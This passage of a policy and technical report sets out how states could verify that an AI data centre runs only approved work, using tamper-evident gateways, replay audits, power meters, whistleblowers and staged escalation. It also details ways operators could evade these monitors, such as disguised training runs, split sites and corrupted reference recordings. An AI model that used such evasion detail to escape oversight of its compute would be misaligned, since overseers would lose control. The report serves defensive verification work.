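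| Inspections of data centres and chip factories | The number and type of chips present or produced | Nobody knows where to look | High; needs access |

Most of these methods detect large operations more easily than small ones. The forbidden run's GPUs need about 8 megawatts if the run takes a year, or 32 if it takes three months. The year-long run is harder to notice in energy records or from space, but it gives investigators and disloyal employees four times as long to expose it. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to catch only large violations, and warn that dividing the chips among several smaller sites would make them harder to find.

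Inspectors can use chip supply records even if they can't find the building. If they count chips as they leave the factories and match them with the chips at declared sites, the difference is the most that can be hidden. But the count has to be very accurate. If manufacturers had sold ten million suitable chips and the records were wrong about 0.1% of them, 10,000 could be missing, enough for the forbidden run. Location checks on the chips themselves would help with those that are switched on and connected. The United States already checks some arms exports before and after delivery under its Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues suggest as a model for AI hardware.

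Whistleblowers can report things that instruments can't detect, such as why a company built a site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knew about a site had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 64% if 50 people knew and 18% if ten did. An operator would choose the people it trusted most, so the real chances could be much lower.

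Rewards can improve whistleblower programmes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and it awarded $83 million in a case involving the investment bank Merrill Lynch. But a government hiding its own cluster could prevent its staff from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. These interviews put employees under pressure from both the inspectors and their own government, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse any lie-detection technology developed for the interviews.

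Intelligence agencies can combine all this evidence with intercepted messages and human sources, and they don't need the other state's permission. But their work is more adversarial than an agreed inspection and harder for third parties to check. A government that finds a hidden site through a spy may be unable to prove its existence to others without exposing the spy.

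## Combining the parts and handling alarms

Suppose the example facility belongs to one of two rival states. Its operator claims that it serves only approved models and does no other large-scale work. The claim covers one building, so the verifier doesn't need to search for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues point out that narrower rules often need fewer checks. For example, a cap on the number of chips a country owns requires a search for hidden clusters but no evidence of what the chips do.

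One possible design divides the 200,000 GPUs among the 350 steel enclosures described earlier, about 570 in each. Every enclosure has its own power meter and a gateway with little more bandwidth than text needs. A single enclosure would need about 14 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the operator trained a model across several enclosures, the training updates would have to pass through the gateways, and a replay would show that no customer request explained the traffic. The operator gives up fast links between enclosures, but serving a model doesn't require them.

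| Layer | What it detects | Cost | What it leaks | What each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gateways per enclosure | Records altered later | $4 million (estimated) | Traffic volume (unknown) | Its own hashing device, optical parts, guards |
| A year's archive | Nothing alone, but replay needs it | $52 million (estimated) | Nothing, because the operator keeps it | The operator's storage |
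| Replay of 3,000 records a day in an auditing environment | False records making up 0.1% of the total, with 95% probability (estimated) | $3.5 million (estimated) | 23 bits a year (estimated) | Its own cluster, optical parts, guards |
| One power meter per enclosure | 87% of the best-disguised training runs within a day (estimated by simulation) | Unknown | At most 350 bits a day (estimated) | The meters, their seals and the analysis |
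| Monthly wipe of working memory | A model hidden in memory (rate unknown) | $25 million a year in lost sales (estimated) | Unknown | The timing device |
| Enclosures and filters | Nothing alone, but they limit hidden links to about 5,000 bits a second each (estimated) | $12–52 million (estimated) | Unknown | Inspectors |
| Guards and random inspections | Tampering and extra cables (rate unknown) | Unknown | What inspectors see (unknown) | The guards |
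| Whistleblower channel | Anything staff know about (rate unknown) | Unknown | What staff reveal (unknown) | The people who run it |

Nobody has measured any of these figures at a working data centre. The measurements behind them come from single machines and small test rigs.

The known one-off costs total $72 million to $112 million, at $1.15 to the euro. That is 0.8% to 1.2% of the data centre's estimated price of $9.3 billion. The unknown items could add more than $800 million before the total reached 10% of that price. The memory wipes are a yearly cost, and over four years they would cost about as much as all the equipment. Wiping a few enclosures at a time at night, when demand is low, would reduce this cost.

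The archive is the easiest item to cut. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for a short period, perhaps days, when no discrepancies appear. A one-month archive would need about $4 million of drives and reduce the one-off total to between $24 million and $64 million, but the verifier could not then re-examine records more than a month old with better software.

The design can't support the stricter claim that at most 0.1% of capacity went to anything else. That share is 200 GPUs, and the operator could use one GPU in each of 200 enclosures for small, separate jobs. Every training run tested in the power simulations took at least 20% of the load.

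### What more trust makes unnecessary

A domestic regulator that trusts the chip maker can drop the enclosures, the memory wipes and the jointly built gateways, and can replace the three auditing clusters with one server that has a trusted execution environment. Baker and colleagues add that anyone who trusts the counters on the chip doesn't need outside sensors to estimate computation. But the operator's software handles the readings, so the regulator should keep some power meters until secure counters, which are still in development, are available.

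Protected hardware should be used mainly for audits. If encryption slowed every server by 2%, the example facility, when fully occupied, would lose about $500 million a year in sales, several times the cost of the equipment in the rival-state design.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies that signed the Trump administration's AI accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The reported milestones don't include tamper-evident records. Without these, an auditor has to rely on whatever records the company chose to keep.

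A customer checking a cloud provider needs even less, because it only wants to know that the promised model wrote the replies it paid for. Whatever else the provider's GPUs do is irrelevant. Baker and colleagues class this as a positive rule, which needs only the accuracy check. The customer already has the prompts and replies, so it can wait until the replies arrive before choosing which ones to check. At the speed Anthropic reported for FlashProve, 300 proofs would take about 45 minutes on an H100. They would have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, if the service met FlashProve's limits on length and arithmetic.

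Attestation is the other option, but *AViD Workshop 2026* cautions that current protected hardware is typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

| Task | Rival states | Domestic regulator | Cloud customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the work | Jointly checked gateways | Operator's logs, hashed every hour | Customer's own copies |
| Check the model | Replay in three clusters | Replay in one protected server | Attestation or sampled proofs |
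| Find unrecorded work | Meters and memory wipes | Meters, later secure counters | Not needed |
| Block hidden links | Enclosures and filters | Not needed | Not needed |
| Prevent tampering | Guards from both sides | Unannounced inspections | Rely on the provider |

### When a second layer helps

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, would by itself cover accuracy, compliance, unrecorded work and hidden sites, so a second layer would serve as a backup. The design for the example facility has much less redundancy. Its replays check recorded work and its meters are meant to detect unrecorded training, so neither can take over if the other fails.

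If two layers look for the same violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their separate detection rates. Suppose that a meter has an 87% chance of detecting a hidden training run, and that the 50 people who know about it have a combined 64% chance of reporting it. Together they detect it with a probability of

1 − 0.13 × 0.36 ≈ 95%

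This calculation should exclude the 95% detection rate for replay, because replay can't check training that the operator never recorded. The 87% is an average, and if the operator chose a training pace that the meter tends to miss, the verifier would depend almost entirely on the whistleblowers.

Layers don't fail independently if one event can disable them both. Call the probability of such an event *c*. The combined rate becomes

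(1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)]

Two layers that each have a 90% chance of detecting cheating, and that fail independently, have a 99% chance of detecting it together. If there is a 5% chance that corrupt guards disable both, the combined chance falls to 94%. Adding a third 90% layer protected by the same guards would raise it by less than one percentage point, while halving the chance of corruption would raise it by about two and a half, so it is better to make the guards more reliable than to add a layer.

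The design has at least four shared weak points:

- **Guards:** They protect the gateways, meter seals, enclosures and auditing clusters. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.
- **Chip supplier:** If all three auditing clusters use the operator's type of GPU for exact replay, one hidden function could corrupt every verdict. The verifier could emulate the GPU on other hardware, but one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees put the cost at around 10,000 times that of a normal run. Emulating three of the day's 3,000 records would still take the equivalent of only about 25 GPU-hours.
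- **Reference recordings:** If all the meters use the same definition of permitted work, a little training hidden in it could blind them all, as it blinded the detector in Kimpson's tests on a single GPU.
- **Replay:** The energy calculation by Kimpson and colleagues needs another method to confirm the declared work. If an operator can fool the replay, the energy calculation fails too.

People who might report cheating can protect the technical layers as well as add to them. Baker and colleagues argue that defeating a sensor takes accomplices, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

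### A thousand false alarms a day

At the 1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used, a day's 288 five-minute recordings would produce about three false alarms for each honest enclosure and about 1,000 across all 350. A separate meter for each enclosure makes hidden training easier to detect, but it also multiplies the false alarms.

Suppose one enclosure is secretly training a model, using the disguise that worked best in the simulations, which escapes detection in 73% of recordings. It would cause about 78 alarms a day, or 7% of all alarms in the building. An inspector who investigated alarms at random would usually find a false one. But 78 alarms from one enclosure stand out when the others average three a day, so the verifier should count each enclosure's alarms over a whole day.

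| Rule for starting an investigation | False alarms across the facility |
|---|---|
| Any flagged recording | 1,000 a day |
| 10 flagged recordings from one enclosure in a day | 2 a week |
| 15 flagged recordings from one enclosure in a day | 1 in about 25 years |

The last two rows assume that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. This will often be untrue in real data centres. For example, an enclosure whose customer requests arrive at regular intervals can look like training almost all the time, and would then exceed either threshold every day. Observing for longer removes random alarms but not those with a lasting cause, which someone has to explain.

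A second sensor can either catch more violations or reduce false alarms, depending on how the verifier combines the two. For example, two independent sensors might each detect 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of honest recordings. If either can trigger an alarm, together they detect 99% of violations and wrongly flag about 2% of honest recordings. If an alarm requires both, they detect 81% of violations and wrongly flag 0.01% of honest recordings. The parties could use both rules, so that a flag from one sensor is enough to prompt a question but an inspection requires flags from both.

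### Telling a fault from a violation

Cankaya notes that a verifier can't tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

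He separates three kinds of failure in an audit. If the operator can't produce a record that matches its hash, the operator has failed the challenge outright. If a replay gives a different result, the log may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the work may not be what the operator claimed. Disagreement among the auditing clusters also calls for an investigation.

The first rule is harsh on an operator that keeps only one copy of its archive. If 1% of the drives failed, a sample of 3,000 records from the whole archive would include about 30 that an honest operator could no longer produce. Adding a fifth more drives to hold error-correcting data would prevent most such losses and cost about $10 million.

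When a replay doesn't match the record, the verifier can first repeat the check on different machines. If the mismatch came from a random error in the first replay, it will probably disappear, but a false record will fail again. The verifier can then test 300 more records from the same server and hour, which takes about 15 minutes of GPU time on each cluster. If 1% of the server's records from that hour are false, the test has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

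A yearly allowance for unexplained mismatches would be dangerous. If the parties accepted a mismatch in one of every 100,000 records as normal, they might see only 11 a year in the daily samples. But the samples cover a tiny part of the facility's output, so those 11 could represent many millions of false replies. Investigators should look for the cause of each mismatch, even when the total looks normal.

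### Asking for more, one step at a time

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Applied to one enclosure, they could work as follows.

| Response | What the verifier learns | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | The operator's explanation | Staff time |
| Investigate the enclosure | A verdict on 3,000 more records | About 7.5 GPU-hours |
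| Release more information | Kilobytes of results, or the records themselves | Possible exposure of algorithms or customer data |
| Pause the enclosure | That any violation there has stopped | About $200,000 a day in lost sales |
| Impose a partial penalty | Nothing new | As agreed in advance |

At the third step, the operator's own employees, who may already have access to the records, could read them first. Baker and colleagues would let the verifier read code only if earlier checks were not enough. The parties also need deadlines, or an operator could finish its secret work while answering questions. The agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

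The International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to ambiguous findings by taking a new inventory of a plant's nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent here would be to wipe an enclosure's working memory and reload the approved model. This would take about 43 minutes and cost roughly $6,000 in lost sales. Inspectors should first store an encrypted copy of the memory, because the wipe would destroy any evidence of a violation.

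In arms control, inspectors have used an agreed second measurement to resolve an ambiguity. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, without opening the missile.

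A power alarm could lead to a similar second test. If the operator says a repeating program caused the alarm, the auditing environment can rerun that program while a meter records its power draw. Help Net Security argues that AI has no physical signal comparable to neutrons, because weights and code give no outward sign of how a model would behave, such as whether it would escalate a conflict. This objection is strong when the dispute is about a model's future behaviour, but weaker when it is about which program ran.

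Someone also has to run the procedure. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat that compares narrow reports with other monitoring data and requests access when the evidence suggests a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts, since arms-control scholars have found such commissions useful for resolving misunderstandings early. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations within their control. If a provider promptly reports a customer, the customer is more likely to be responsible than the provider, but a provider that doesn't report may be implicated.

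### Testing the system before relying on it

The parties should first run the system on honest work alone, to learn how often it raises alarms and why. To be 95% confident that false alarms average no more than one a month, they need about three months without a false alarm. This trial should cover busy periods, breakdowns and software updates, because alarm rates in a quiet period are a poor guide to those in normal service.

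Both sides should then attack the system. The operator's team could try to train a model unnoticed, and the verifier's team could try to extract a random key planted among the weights. Catching 59 attacks in a row would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the system detects at least 95% of attacks, but only attacks like those in the test. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilots, then bringing in world-class attackers such as intelligence agencies, and only then manufacturing at scale. They also suggest publishing some details for outside review and keeping others secret, so that an operator can't prepare for every check.

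The parties should publish the failure criteria before the tests, so that neither can redefine success afterwards. For the example facility, the system could fail if:

- the verifier's team recovers more of the planted key than the leakage budget allows;
- a training job that fills one enclosure goes undetected for a week;
- honest work causes more than one unexplained alarm a month;
- someone replaces or bypasses a sensor without being noticed.

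A new generation of GPUs changes the power draw, arithmetic and memory speed, so the parties would have to repeat all the tests. A software update might need only new reference recordings and a few replays, as long as it left the sensors unchanged.

### Pilots under way

Current pilots test parts of such a system. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with approximate replay on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot could show whether captured traffic contains enough information to repeat the work. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Amodo has also successfully used programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays.

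Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. In the first design, a separate control board starts before the server, checks its firmware and signs its power readings. The targets include detecting when someone moves GPUs without permission or when network traffic exceeds an approved limit. The builders must fix every security flaw rated high or critical found during the test cycle.

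Lucid Computing also aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10% on H100 benchmarks. At the example facility, a 10% error would equal the work of 20,000 GPUs. Meeting the target on benchmarks wouldn't show that the estimate remains accurate when an operator deliberately changes how much energy each operation takes.

Export controls could provide a larger trial. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips would be useful now and would test methods for later international agreements. It rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but audits of the computing power that cloud providers supply to customers as novel. The audits would be more similar to monitoring the example facility, because they examine how a data centre uses its chips as well as where the chips are.
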